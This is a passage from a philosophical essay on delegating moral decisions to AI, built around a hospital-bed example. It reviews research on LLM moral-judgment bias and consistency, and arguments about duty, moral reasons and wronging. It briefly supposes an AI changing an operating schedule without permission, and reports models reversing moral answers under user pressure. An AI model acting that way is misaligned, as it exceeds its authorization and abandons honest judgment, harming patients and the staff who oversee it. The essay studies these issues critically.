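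Huang's scale measures bias from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. With its reasoning mode off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.70 for bias between the answer words "yes" and "no", meaning it was on average 70 percentage points less likely to back a course of action when that meant saying "yes" than when it meant saying "no". It also tended to choose whichever option came last, but had almost no preference for approving or rejecting as such.

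GPT-5.6-Luna, also with reasoning off, had a bias of only −0.08 on the ordinary yes/no test, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. It leaned towards approving when asked whether it approved, and towards opposing when asked whether it opposed. An ordinary audit would have ranked it among the best models and missed its largest bias. Huang tested the ten models in 23 configurations and found at least one bias in each. Newer models weren't reliably better, although Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting had only small biases.

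The models seem to have fairly stable underlying views. When Huang let them answer in their own words and had other models classify the answers, the results closely matched the models' ratings on numerical scales, with a median correlation of 0.87. A hospital could therefore avoid much of the problem by not asking for a yes-or-no answer. It would then have a better idea of the model's verdict, but would still need to know whether that verdict was sound.

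### Noticing what matters

A good verdict depends on noticing the relevant considerations, and the evidence on whether models do this is more encouraging. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 1,000 dilemmas with philosopher-written checklists of what a good analysis should include. Leading models' answers scored only around 70 percent. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue that this score underrates the models, because nobody fits every consideration into a single answer. They instead asked the models to write checklists, as the philosophers had.

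In a sample of 100 cases, checklists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84 to 89 percent of what was in the philosophers' checklists. For every point the models missed, they raised more than two that the philosophers had missed. Some of the models' low original scores were due to problems with the philosophers' checklists. Zhu and Lazar found that 44 percent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

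However, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, captured 86 percent of the philosophers' points in its checklists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its ordinary answers scored only 54 percent. Zhu and Lazar take this to mean that even small models have enough moral knowledge. But a long, generic checklist might capture most of the points whoever writes it. In either case, a checklist can't show which model would weigh the considerations well.

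The models' task was also easier because somebody had already summarised each case. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99 percent of the work for the model and testing it on the last 1 percent. Only one of the 69 evaluations they surveyed gave models a raw stream of information to search for morally relevant details. Someone reading Suarez's medical record would have to work out from a brief note and a prescription for the wrong illness that his first doctor had treated him badly.

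In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Kilov, Hendy and colleagues likewise criticise tests that rely on prepackaged scenarios. Irrelevant details can also distract models. Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional content shifted models' judgements by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases.

Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with other researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, proposed better tests in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature in 2026. They distinguish moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing well at scale, whether or not a decision made without understanding can be good enough.

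Their tests would use new dilemmas, since models have probably read the published ones and the commentary on them. Researchers would vary the wording and format, then change both morally relevant and irrelevant features. UAB Reporter (2026), a university news service, gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but acceptable when planning a surprise party. Whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday should make no difference. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, told the Reporter that he doesn't think current systems are morally competent, though future ones might be.

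### How people decide who should get a kidney

Some developers try to capture human moral judgement more directly by asking people to choose between two patients at a time and fitting a mathematical model to their choices. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation to see what such models leave out. The participants imagined sitting on a hospital committee and discussed which features of a patient should count. They then made three choices between patients who differed in, for example, years waiting, number of dependants and years of life they would gain.

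In one comparison, patient A had a dependant and would gain 10 years of life, while patient B had no dependants and would gain 20. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One did so because 10 years might allow a child to grow up before losing a parent, and another because A had waited longer. A model fitted only to their choices would treat these two participants as the same.

The standard approach is a linear model, which gives each patient a score such as:

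score = *a* × years of life gained + *b* × dependants + *c* × years waiting

Many participants described their decisions roughly as adding up weighted points and giving the kidney to the patient with the higher score, but none could give precise weights. Ten of the 20 treated some features in ways that a linear model can't represent. One said it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether there were one or two, since the suffering would be enormous in both cases.

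Suppose such a person would sacrifice five years of expected life to favour a parent over someone without children, but not even one year to favour a parent of two over a parent of one. The first preference requires *b* to be more than five times *a*, while the second requires *b* to be less than *a*. No positive weights satisfy both, so the linear model must get some of this person's choices wrong however much data it has.

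Participants also let one feature affect the importance of another, for example by counting dependants only if they were young. Some considered a second feature only when patients were similar on the first. A more flexible model could represent these patterns, though it might be harder to inspect. It would still have difficulty representing the judgments of the four participants who changed their minds during the interview, often while explaining their reasons, and of the six who were unsure of their answers.

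People may ignore a feature because they think it's unfair to count it or because six features are too many to keep in mind, and a machine needs to reproduce only the first kind of omission. The study was also small, and people's explanations may not reflect the real reasons for their choices. Its criticisms apply to simple preference models, whereas a language model can at least be told that a second child shouldn't count. Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with significant human oversight.

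### Judging a case and acting on it

In most of these tests, the system reads a description of a case and gives a verdict. A deployed system may also have software tools that let it open files, send messages or assign beds. Snoswell and colleagues argue that language models' moral understanding far exceeds their moral behaviour and doesn't predict it. The resource-allocation experiment in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* showed that a model's behaviour can fail to match its moral understanding even without tools.

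A system that acts on its moral judgments can also fail in new ways. It might judge well between Webster and Suarez and then change the operating schedule without permission. It might also give in to pressure from a surgeon who wants the bed. *Google DeepMind wants to know if chatbots are just virtue signaling*, an article in MIT Technology Review, notes that models may reverse a moral answer when the user disagrees.

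A hospital would therefore have to test the whole system on a simulated ward, with real permissions, incomplete records and staff who argue back, rather than rely on a questionnaire.

### The missing answer key

Even if a machine passed all these tests, Scully and Goldberg would still disagree about whether it had chosen the right patient. This is the verification problem: when people dispute the moral truth, they have no agreed answer to check the machine's answer against.

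One way to test a system's moral judgments is to have an expert supply the correct answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist. For each case, she rated how strongly every option satisfied or violated four duties, such as respect for autonomy, and said which option was right. The program then looked for a rule that explained her answers. It needed one definite answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Even a perfect score would have shown only that its judgments matched those of its trainer.

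Using a majority of experts creates a different problem, because majority preferences can be circular. Suppose three doctors rank Webster, Suarez and a third patient, Jones. The first prefers Webster to Suarez to Jones, the second Suarez to Jones to Webster, and the third Jones to Webster to Suarez. Two of the three prefer Webster to Suarez, two prefer Suarez to Jones, and two prefer Jones to Webster. A machine that agreed with the majority about every pair could not put the three patients in a consistent order.

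That machine would fail a test of transitivity, which requires anyone who ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. In cases like that of the three doctors, no machine can score perfectly on both majority agreement and transitivity. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) applies a transitivity test to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The method uses the probabilities a model gives to possible next words, so the researchers had to leave out Claude and run the others without reasoning.

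Developers can also write the answer key themselves. In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) trained models to make "moral" decisions about university admissions and loans. They produced the correct answers with a formula that weights consequences, duties and principles separately. They suggest, for example, weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a consequentialist, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for an approach closer to medical ethics.

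In a simplified, invented example, admitting an applicant scores 0.9 for consequences, 0.3 for duty and 0.5 for principles, and the pass mark is 0.6. The applicant is admitted under the first set of weights, which gives a total of 0.80, but rejected under the second, which gives 0.50. A model could learn either set of decisions perfectly. Aijaz and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might translate the applicants' details into moral terms differently without being wrong.

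Hospitals let Goodwill decide even though there is no answer key for checking her moral judgments either. The verification problem therefore doesn't show that machines judge worse than people, but it undermines claims that they judge better, unless those claims are about something people can check.

AI systems can be tested on moral questions that almost everyone answers the same way, such as whether a patient should lose a hospital bed because of her surname. A system that gets these wrong is unfit to decide harder ones. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that models mirror human preferences when there is little ambiguity, but become uncertain or exaggerate biases in complex cases. Passing the clear cases is therefore only weak evidence that a system can judge the cases people argue over.

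Consistency tests can reveal errors without an agreed correct answer, which makes them especially useful in disputed cases. If a machine favours Webster when a case is worded one way and Suarez when it is worded another, at least one verdict is wrong, or neither patient has the stronger claim and the machine is choosing arbitrarily. However, these tests can't detect a prejudice that the machine applies every time.

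A third reply is to compare the machine's judgements with those people would reach after reflection. The usual method is reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. *Limitations of Computational Morality* says the method has the advantage of letting people start from different moral commitments, but doubts that developers can turn it into an algorithm without a clearer account of ethics in practice. The kidney interviews support using considered judgements, since some participants revised their views after only a short discussion. But people may still disagree after careful reflection, and if a fluent chatbot helps them reflect, its style may influence their conclusions.

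Snoswell and colleagues propose assessing whether a machine is reasonable, rather than whether it gives the single correct answer. Its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, rest on adequate reasons, and be consistent across similar cases, and its mistakes should be reasonable ones. This is a fair standard for human colleagues too. However, none of the 69 evaluations they surveyed tested whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

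### Narrow and open-ended decisions

The case for delegation is strongest when people have already settled the moral question and can recognise most mistakes. A model could apply the ethics committee's rule about who finished preparatory treatment first, or approve insurance claims that clearly meet published criteria. Staff could give the model each case in several wordings and decide the case themselves whenever its verdict changed. They would also need to check a sample of the verdicts that stayed the same, because a model can be consistently wrong.

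Letting a model choose between Webster and Suarez on the merits is harder to justify. If both choices are reasonable, the model can't go badly wrong in this case, but a coin toss would be just as safe and couldn't acquire a hidden preference for one type of patient. To prefer the model, the hospital would need evidence that the model weighs claims better than chance or a simple rule. Agreement with human raters doesn't provide that evidence when the raters are divided.

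There is even less support for delegating open-ended decisions, where the machine would have to identify what is at stake, determine what information it needs and act, perhaps in situations its developers never considered. Only three of the evaluations in *Beyond Verdicts* tested whether models could detect that they needed more information. The checklist results do support a more modest use, in which Goodwill could ask a model what she might have overlooked in the two files, check its suggestions against the records, and make the decision herself.

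## Whether a moral decision must be made for moral reasons

Suppose the hospital's machine correctly gives the last bed to Suarez and gets every later case right too. A consequentialist would have no remaining objection. Some duty-based philosophers would still object, because they think a decider's reasons matter and doubt that a machine chooses anything for a moral reason.

### Acting from duty

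The objection goes back to Kant's example of a shopkeeper in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). The shopkeeper charges inexperienced customers the same price as everyone else, but only because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant says that the shopkeeper acts in accordance with duty but not from duty, so his honesty has no moral worth.

Bed-allocation software seems at best to resemble Kant's shopkeeper, who charges customers fairly but does so out of self-interest. The software may do what duty requires, but presumably not because duty requires it. Kant's distinction is about how much moral credit an agent deserves, which isn't a hospital's concern when it buys software. To object to delegation, a Kantian needs a further premise, such as that some decisions must be made by an agent who can act from duty.

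Kant's test of right action makes this premise more tempting, because it applies to maxims. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and it includes her circumstances and her purpose. The test asks whether she could will that everybody act on the same maxim. Kant's own example is a man who borrows money by making a promise that he doesn't intend to keep. In an invented hospital version, a surgeon's maxim is "When I want a bed for my patient, I will exaggerate how ill she is, so that she goes ahead of the others." The test runs as follows:

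1. Imagine that every surgeon acts on this maxim. If they all add two points to their patients' severity scores, the ranking is the same as if they had all told the truth.
2. The staff who assign beds learn to expect exaggeration and stop trusting the scores.
3. Exaggerating no longer moves anyone up the list, so the maxim defeats its own purpose.
4. The surgeon can't consistently will both her maxim and a world in which everyone follows it. She must not act on it.

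A machine with a decent model of how staff behave could work through these steps, but it would have more trouble supplying the maxim. Another surgeon might enter the same inflated score because she thinks the form underrates her patient's disease and wants to show the real risk, and her maxim might pass. The first surgeon could also describe her maxim so narrowly, perhaps by including the patient's age and surname, that universal adoption would change almost nothing. Kantians reject this because the surgeon isn't acting on the narrow principle. When a program enters an inflated score, there may be no fact about which principle it is acting on. Its developers could test its written objective instead, but that would be a test of their own maxim.

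On Kant's view, the machine also couldn't respond to the result in the right way. A program can label an action "impermissible" and block it, but a good Kantian agent holds back because she recognises that she couldn't will her maxim as a law for everyone.

### Could engineers build a Kantian machine?

The philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued in 2009 that building a machine to act from duty would conflict with Kantian ethics. White's *Autonomous Reboot* presents the argument as a dilemma. A Kantian moral agent has to be rational and free, and a free agent can act immorally. A machine whose rules determine everything it does isn't free, so it isn't a Kantian moral agent, however well it behaves.

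If engineers created a free machine, it would have dignity, and Tonkens thinks that by making it for our own purposes we would treat it merely as a means. We would also owe it rights and a status like our own, which he assumes its makers don't want to grant. They also wouldn't have the perfectly reliable machine they set out to build. *What Can A Robot Teach Us about Kantian Ethics* similarly concludes that we cannot morally want robots to be more than simulations of moral agents, because a robot could be a genuine moral agent only if its makers made it able to act immorally.

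White accepts much of Tonkens's reading of Kant but draws the opposite conclusion, that Kantians must create fully autonomous machines and grant human rights to the right kinds of machine. Benossi and Bernecker, in *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, argue that robots can't meet Kant's standards of moral agency, and that we are permitted to prevent them from ever doing so if our intention is consistent with respect for human life and its rational nature.

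It seems too quick to claim that making a free machine would wrong it. Kant forbids treating someone *merely* as a means. Parents who have a child partly so that she can take over the farm don't do this if they also let her choose another life. The makers of a free machine could give it the same choice, but if it chose other work, a hospital that had relied on it would still need someone to assign its beds. The other half of the dilemma matters more to a hospital today. Software that only follows its programming can't act from duty, although it also can't be wronged in Kant's sense.

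### Judgement that nobody can write down

In a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two influential arguments against letting machines make moral decisions. According to *Should We Stop Killer Robots* (2015), a blog post about the paper, they complained that earlier objections were contingent on shortcomings that better technology might remove. They wanted an objection that would still hold if the weapons worked perfectly.

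The first argument is that nobody can write morality down as a set of rules that an agent could apply without moral judgement, and that machines, which can only follow such rules, therefore can't do everything a good moral judge does. Philosophers with very different theories accept the claim about rules. John Stuart Mill thought that no rule of conduct could be without exceptions. Ross told agents to study a situation until they reached a considered opinion about which duty was weightiest. Even Hooker, who wants rules to dominate moral decisions, thinks it can take sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies.

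Machine learning weakens the claim that machines can't match a good judge's verdicts because written rules can't. A language model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text in which people argue about particular cases, make exceptions and change their minds, without being given a complete list of moral rules. A trained model is still a program, but the failure of written rules doesn't show that every computation, however large, would also fail.

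The argument then becomes a prediction that learned patterns will fail in unfamiliar cases. This worry is serious, but better training might resolve it, so it is the kind of contingent objection that Purves and his co-authors wanted to avoid.

### Right answers without right reasons

Their second argument grants that machines might decide as well as humans. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country happens to be fighting a just war against an army drawn mostly from that group, and he kills only enemy soldiers whom the laws of war allow him to kill. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who fights just as lawfully but is unmoved by the harm he does. Most people would be uneasy about deploying either man, even if a morally better soldier would have killed the same people.

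Purves and his co-authors think the unease is justified because neither soldier acts for the reasons that make the killing permissible. They argue that a machine can't act for those reasons either. On one common account, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire. On another, it requires the agent to treat some consideration as counting in favour of the act. They hold that AI can't meet either requirement, and conclude that there is a moral reason against letting it make life-and-death decisions even if it never makes a mistake.

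The racist soldier is the weaker comparison, since he has a bad motive and the machine has no motive at all. The sociopath is closer to the machine, although it is hard to imagine him without also wondering how he will behave unsupervised. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short reply in *Res Publica*, disputes that the argument is an objection in principle to deploying such weapons.

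Purves and his co-authors accept that their objection would be outweighed if machines made significantly fewer moral mistakes than soldiers. They also accept the odd implication that a smart mine, which could tell soldiers from civilians, would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary mine, because only the smart mine chooses whom to kill. The smart mine would still be a moral improvement in that it would spare civilians.

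The same comparison can be made in the hospital case. The objection applies to a machine that always picks the patient with the stronger claim, but not to a coin toss, which would pick the wrong patient half the time. Nobody who thought Suarez had a much stronger claim would prefer the coin toss. So if the objection has any weight here, it must be fairly minor compared with getting the answer right.

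### A life to answer with

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, thinks that the project of building moral machines rests on a misunderstanding of ethics. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, he argues that a moral problem belongs to the person who faces it. In his main example, Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, Zack will most likely live for another decade with a reduced quality of life. If they don't, he will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Zack is a utilitarian philosopher who argued for helping the greatest number but often put his own family first. Adam can't decide, so he installs an app that predicts very accurately what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well.

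Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments, and Charles, who takes an engineer's advice about a car that won't start. Brian and Charles are sensible. If the advice turns out wrong, they can console themselves that they relied on the best information available. Adam seems foolish and shallow, and he can't console himself in the same way. Any remorse he later feels will be about what he decided.

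Sparrow also thinks that moral advice works differently from technical advice. Anyone reliable can tell Brian what his mortgage will cost, but the most valuable moral advice comes from someone who has faced something similar, and its weight depends on her life, her character and how seriously she means it. The same words can be profound coming from her and banal on a tea towel. A machine has no life that could show it understands what is at stake, and no face or voice that could show us it was sincere. Sparrow adds that a moral decision could not be a decision *for* the machine, because we can't make sense of guilt blighting its life or forgiveness transforming it.

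If he is right, no accuracy test could show that a machine is wise. He denies that there is a body of ethical truths to train it on, or that moral authority is a matter of reliability. But he allows that a machine can help in the way a book does, so Goodwill could still ask a model what she might have overlooked.

But Adam's case is persuasive largely because Zack is his father. Goodwill isn't related to Webster or Suarez. If her shift ended at six, a colleague could make the decision, and nobody would call Goodwill shallow for going home. Sparrow could reply that the decision would then be the colleague's, and that the colleague, unlike the software, could feel remorse. This reply is consistent, but it requires only that some human can answer for the decision. Perhaps the people who chose the software could do that. Sparrow concludes that designers or users do all the ethics involved in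 AI, and that when the stakes are high enough this may be a strong reason not to use it.

### The Moral Room

Eggert considers whether it would be enough for a machine to act as though it had duties. Her Moral Room is based on John Searle's Chinese room, in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. An agent in the Moral Room receives moral problems and follows a moral rulebook to produce decisions. A machine could work like this and treat Suarez exactly as if it knew he had a right to fair consideration.

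For Eggert this isn't enough, because complying with a duty means deliberately doing what morality requires while being aware of the alternatives. She thinks the Moral Room lacks moral receptiveness, which has at least three parts:

- **Perceiving moral features as moral.** Goodwill sees that Suarez's first doctor treated him badly, where someone else might see only a wrong prescription.
- **Reasoning about them.** She can weigh one claim against another, justify a trade-off and cope with a situation unlike any she has met before.
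- **Caring about getting it right.** She wants to do the right thing because it is right, and has scruples about the possibility that she is wrong.

Eggert thinks some decisions should be difficult. When Goodwill sends home a patient who also had a good claim to the bed, something real is lost, and a decider who wasn't troubled by this would be missing something.

The checklists that Zhu and Lazar collected suggest that current models can do much of what the first two parts require, at least when somebody has summarised the case for them. But a checklist can't show that a model cares. Scruples have practical uses, since a worried doctor might ring the ward again to see whether another bed has come free, but engineers could program a machine to double-check close cases without giving it scruples. Eggert's third part therefore counts against such a machine only if caring matters for its own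 sake and not just for its effects.

Eggert leaves open when a decision must be made for moral reasons. She suggests that people's interest in having a human being decide might settle the question for criminal sentencing, and that sorting recycling doesn't require moral receptiveness. The choice between Webster and Suarez is more like sentencing, because it requires a judgement about what is fair and disappoints someone with a real claim. Applying the committee's rule about waiting times is closer to sorting recycling.

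### Indifferent officials

Many duty-based theories don't require good motives for a right act. Ross argued that we have a duty to do certain things but not to do them from a particular motive, because we can't choose our motives at will. A debtor who repays a loan only because he fears being sued has done his duty. White describes a similar approach in machine ethics, Thomas Powers's "limited behaviorism", which treats right acts as equivalent whether a machine or a human performs them. On such a view, a machine that gives the bed to the right patient has done all that duty requires.

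Purves and his co-authors reject this separation. They hold that acting rightly requires the right intention, an idea with a long history in just war theory. They also point out that we care about a police officer's intentions even when she is carrying out official duties.

In everyday life, we accept correct decisions from officials who don't care. If a clerk approves a valid benefits claim without any concern for the claimant, nobody demands that he reconsider it. People would probably be more disturbed by a judge who felt nothing about the sentences she passed. That is partly because they would doubt her judgement in hard cases, which is a worry about competence, but perhaps that isn't the only reason.

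Purves and his co-authors also reply to this comparison that an army can't screen out every sociopath, but tolerating a few is different from deliberately recruiting large numbers of them. A hospital that gave all its bed decisions to software would likewise be choosing indifference as a policy. That may be a reason to hesitate, but it doesn't show that each correct decision the software makes is wrong. If indifference alone made decisions wrong, many correct decisions by human officials would be wrong too.

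Another reply is that the machine doesn't decide anything. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that critics are wrong to describe these weapons as making decisions. If so, the humans who deploy a machine are the ones who need moral reasons, and they may have good ones. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) answers that Heller understates how far machines replace human decision-making and why this matters. Both points apply to the hospital. The board may have excellent moral reasons for buying the software, but it has never heard of Suarez, so none of those reasons is about Suarez.

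### Moral agency without consciousness

Critics often assume that a machine can't respond to moral reasons unless it is conscious, meaning there is something it is like to be that machine. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) examines the capacities that moral agency requires and argues that none of them depends on consciousness.

Actions, beliefs and desires don't always involve conscious experience. Drivers often brake without being aware of every press of the pedal. The belief that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, even though it may lead someone to pack her passport. Somebody can want a marker for a whiteboard without any feeling of wanting. Having a moral concept doesn't require having had the matching feeling either, since a person who has never lost anyone can still have the concept of grief.

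Other philosophers hold that a moral agent must feel moved by moral reasons. Semler replies that if we discovered that an adult's feelings played no part in her moral decisions, we wouldn't conclude that she was unresponsive to reasons. Feelings can also mislead us. As for moral understanding, someone who has never been a refugee can still understand why being one matters morally. If we denied this, we would too easily excuse him for ignoring the moral importance of being a refugee.

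The refugee example doesn't quite establish her conclusion. A man who has never been a refugee has probably been frightened or homesick, so he has some experience to build on, whereas an unconscious machine has none. Semler responds that ordinary sadness doesn't give people an understanding of depression, so extrapolating from their own feelings can't be what produces understanding. But this shows only that having had a related feeling isn't enough for understanding, and it might still be necessary.

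If Semler is right, a machine doesn't need to be conscious to act for moral reasons, though she thinks a machine without consciousness would still be unsuitable for some moral roles. Whether the objection from right reasons applies would then depend on what a particular system can do.

### Do existing systems act for moral reasons?

Semler thinks existing AI systems do not make decisions for moral reasons, and that they lack mental states altogether. She considers two main theories of mental states. Interpretivists such as Dennett attribute beliefs and desires to something when this helps to explain its behaviour. Semler argues that we don't have good reason to do so with language models, partly because they answer inconsistently when the wording of a question changes slightly. Representationalists hold that having mental states requires the right kind of internal representations. Semler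 replies that a model's success at predicting the next word isn't good evidence that it has such representations, because it might be using shortcuts and memorised patterns.

She also argues that even if chatbots act for reasons, those reasons aren't moral ones. Companies train chatbots partly on people's rankings of possible answers. She says a chatbot refuses to write something sexist because the raters ranked sexist answers low, and that it would write such answers if the raters had preferred them. Her comparison, which resembles Kant's shopkeeper example, is with a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

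Semler mainly uses an account of moral understanding that requires an agent to grasp why something is wrong and extend the explanation to similar cases. She cites experiments in which models abandoned correct answers after users made invalid objections, and others in which their accuracy at multiplication fell from nearly perfect to zero as the numbers got longer.

Semler's thesis, finished in January 2025, relies mainly on evidence from GPT-4 and other models of that period, including early versions of OpenAI's o1. Models have since become much better at long chains of reasoning, so the multiplication results are now weak evidence. The consistency that *Artificial Persons* attributes to frontier models also challenges her view, as does the close match Huang found between models' freely worded answers and their ratings. Such stability would make it useful to attribute beliefs to models.

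On the other side, the biases Huang measured and the unstable verdicts in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* support her. Snoswell and colleagues noted a lack of tests of whether a model's stated reasons produce its verdicts. That gap is also crucial here, because an agent acts for a reason only if the reason helps cause the act.

Higher scores don't rebut the comparison with the man and his joke, since his behaviour is perfectly good too. But the comparison assumes that a system trained to win approval must still aim at approval. Natural selection favoured parents who cared for their children because this spread the parents' genes, yet parents care about their children and rarely think about genes. Training on human rankings might similarly produce a system that responds to cruelty itself, or it might produce one that responds only to what raters like.

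Semler accepts that children also learn morality partly from praise and scolding. She says they later become able to reflect critically on moral principles, and she doubts current training methods can give machines this ability. Researchers could investigate this by giving a model cases in which its raters would probably approve of a cruel answer, then examining its internal workings to see what produced its choice. A hospital that rents its software usually couldn't examine the model's internal workings.

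## What is owed to the person the decision is about

Suppose the hospital's software misreads Suarez's record and gives the bed to Webster, and Suarez's cancer spreads while he waits. He has been seriously harmed, but it is less clear that anybody has wronged him. This matters because anyone who wronged him owes him an apology and perhaps compensation, whereas nobody has to apologise if he was only unlucky.

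Duty-based theories usually explain wronging in terms of rights. If Suarez has a right to fair consideration, then somebody has a duty to consider him fairly, and wrongs him by failing to do so. Eggert argues that autonomous systems don't fit this explanation because they have "agency without duties". They act with some independence from humans, but no moral duty binds them. This creates a problem:

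1. To violate a right is to breach the duty that corresponds to it.
2. Machines have no duties.
3. So a machine that harms someone doesn't violate that person's rights.

Humans designed the software and switched it on, and humans have duties. If the hospital never tested the software, the hospital wronged Suarez. But Eggert thinks some systems may act so independently that the harm doesn't trace back to any human's breach of duty. For example, the developers and the hospital might have tested the software as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask, and the fault might have appeared only with a very rare combination of records.

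### Bad luck, and rights without duties

One answer, which Eggert calls the bad luck approach, is that nobody wronged Suarez, just as nobody wrongs a person struck by lightning or attacked by a shark. Eggert finds this unsatisfying because people keep their right not to be harmed when somebody hands a decision to a machine, and harming a person who has that right should have weighty consequences, such as a duty to make amends. She also doubts that the comparison fits, because being hit by an autonomous car is unlike being hit by a trolley that the wind set rolling, though it is also unlike being hit by a reckless driver.

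This argument is incomplete because it mostly identifies a conclusion we would like to avoid. A better reason to reject the comparison with lightning is that the hospital chose the software, knowing it would sometimes make mistakes, and presumably benefited from using it. That could give the hospital a duty to help patients harmed by those mistakes, even if it did nothing wrong beforehand.

Another answer is to reject step 1. In *The Realm of Rights*, Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that something can violate a person's rights without being a moral agent. The software could then have violated Suarez's right, which would give him a stronger claim to compensation than a victim of bad luck has. Jeff McMahan objects that neither a falling boulder nor a charging tiger can be subject to a moral constraint, so neither can violate a right. Eggert suspects that he is correct. She thinks we would probably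 need a new category of agent to save Thomson's view, one that can violate duties without being able to fulfil them in any meaningful way.

The Thomsonian approach also has trouble explaining why Suarez is treated worse than someone hit by a boulder. If something can violate rights without being a moral agent, the boulder violates rights too. The bad luck approach also treats the software and the boulder alike, but as causes of bad luck rather than violators of rights. Eggert wanted to distinguish the two cases.

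Eggert suggests that we owe it to one another to entrust moral judgements only to agents who are capable of wanting to do the right thing. On her view, this is why we wouldn't appoint a psychopath as a judge, and why delegating a moral decision to a machine may be a distinct wrong. If so, the hospital wronged Suarez after all. But it wronged Webster in the same way, even though she got the bed, so this wrong doesn't account for Suarez's main grievance, which is presumably that he didn't get it.

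### Camilla's three options

Semler thinks this mismatch shows what is wrong with delegating moral decisions to machines. In her main example, an executive called Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees because of budget cuts. There is a correct answer about whom to dismiss, but Camilla doesn't have time to find it, and company policy lets her delegate the decision. She can flip a coin, ask her assistant manager or use the company's AI system.

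The coin is a bad choice because it is unreliable. The assistant manager has a good record and can explain his decisions. Semler stipulates that the AI system is reliable too, that it can supply good reasons, and that it would choose the same employee as the assistant, who is also the one Camilla would choose if she had time. Even so, Semler argues that Camilla may delegate to the assistant but not to the system:

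1. When the assistant decides, he forms beliefs and intentions and acts on them. His decision is a moral action.
2. The AI system has no beliefs or intentions, so its output is mere behaviour.
3. Behaviour can harm people but can't wrong them. A robotic vacuum cleaner that bumps into a child does something bad, but it doesn't breach a duty to the child.
4. So if the system selects an employee called Fabiana, she can't claim that the selection wronged her, even if it was a mistake.
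5. Being able to make such a claim is valuable, and Camilla has taken it away from her.

To support step 5, Semler imagines that someone called Marcel breaks his arm in a fall. If an angry passer-by pushed him, Marcel can demand an apology, compensation and an acknowledgement that he didn't deserve it, but if the wind knocked him over, he can't demand anything. Semler stresses that Fabiana has no complaint about the decision in the first place, rather than a complaint with no one to take it to.

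Step 2 relies on Semler's view that existing AI systems lack mental states. She says a modified version of the argument would still apply to systems that could act but couldn't act morally, since Camilla would then be replacing a moral action with a mere action.

### Is it better to be harmed without being wronged?

Marcel might well prefer to be hurt by the wind. His arm would hurt just as much, but he wouldn't have to live with knowing that someone attacked him. Fabiana might similarly prefer a computer's mistake to her manager's injustice.

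Semler replies that this overlooks what it means to have rights. If the firm went bankrupt and everyone lost their jobs, nobody would have a complaint, and the firm would still have respected everyone's rights. Camilla, by contrast, deliberately has a machine select Fabiana. The selection then can't violate Fabiana's right to a fair decision, but it can't respect that right either, which makes the right trivial. Semler compares Camilla to someone who never makes promises so that she can never break one. Her friends avoid some disappointments but also lose the benefits of having promises from her.

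The reply works only if a machine's decision can't respect Fabiana's right. But people often respect rights by choosing a fair procedure. Semler allows that Camilla might flip a coin if the two employees were equal in every relevant way. A coin can't respect anyone, so the respect must come from Camilla, who has a good reason to flip it. She could also have a good reason to use the AI system, if she had checked that it was fair.

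Semler could answer that a tie is different. When the employees are equal, neither has a stronger claim that a coin toss could disregard. In the original case, one of them deserves to stay, and somebody should recognise this. The distinction is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend more on whether a person has considered the employee's claim than on whether she can be wronged.

### Does Camilla wrong Fabiana?

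Another objection is that Fabiana has a valid complaint against Camilla, who chose to use the system. Semler answers that Fabiana's actual complaint is that the company should have dismissed her colleague instead. If Camilla wronged her only by using an algorithm, Fabiana can object to its use but not to the mistaken dismissal. Semler argues that spreading responsibility among Camilla, the developers and even the system wouldn't help, because the wrong they were responsible for still wouldn't be the decision to dismiss Fabiana.

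This reply is weaker than it looks, because an AI system can't dismiss anyone. It produces a name, and then Camilla or someone else at the company dismisses Fabiana. If the company had instead dismissed her after a faulty drug test, she would complain that it had dismissed her unjustly, not just that it had chosen a bad test.

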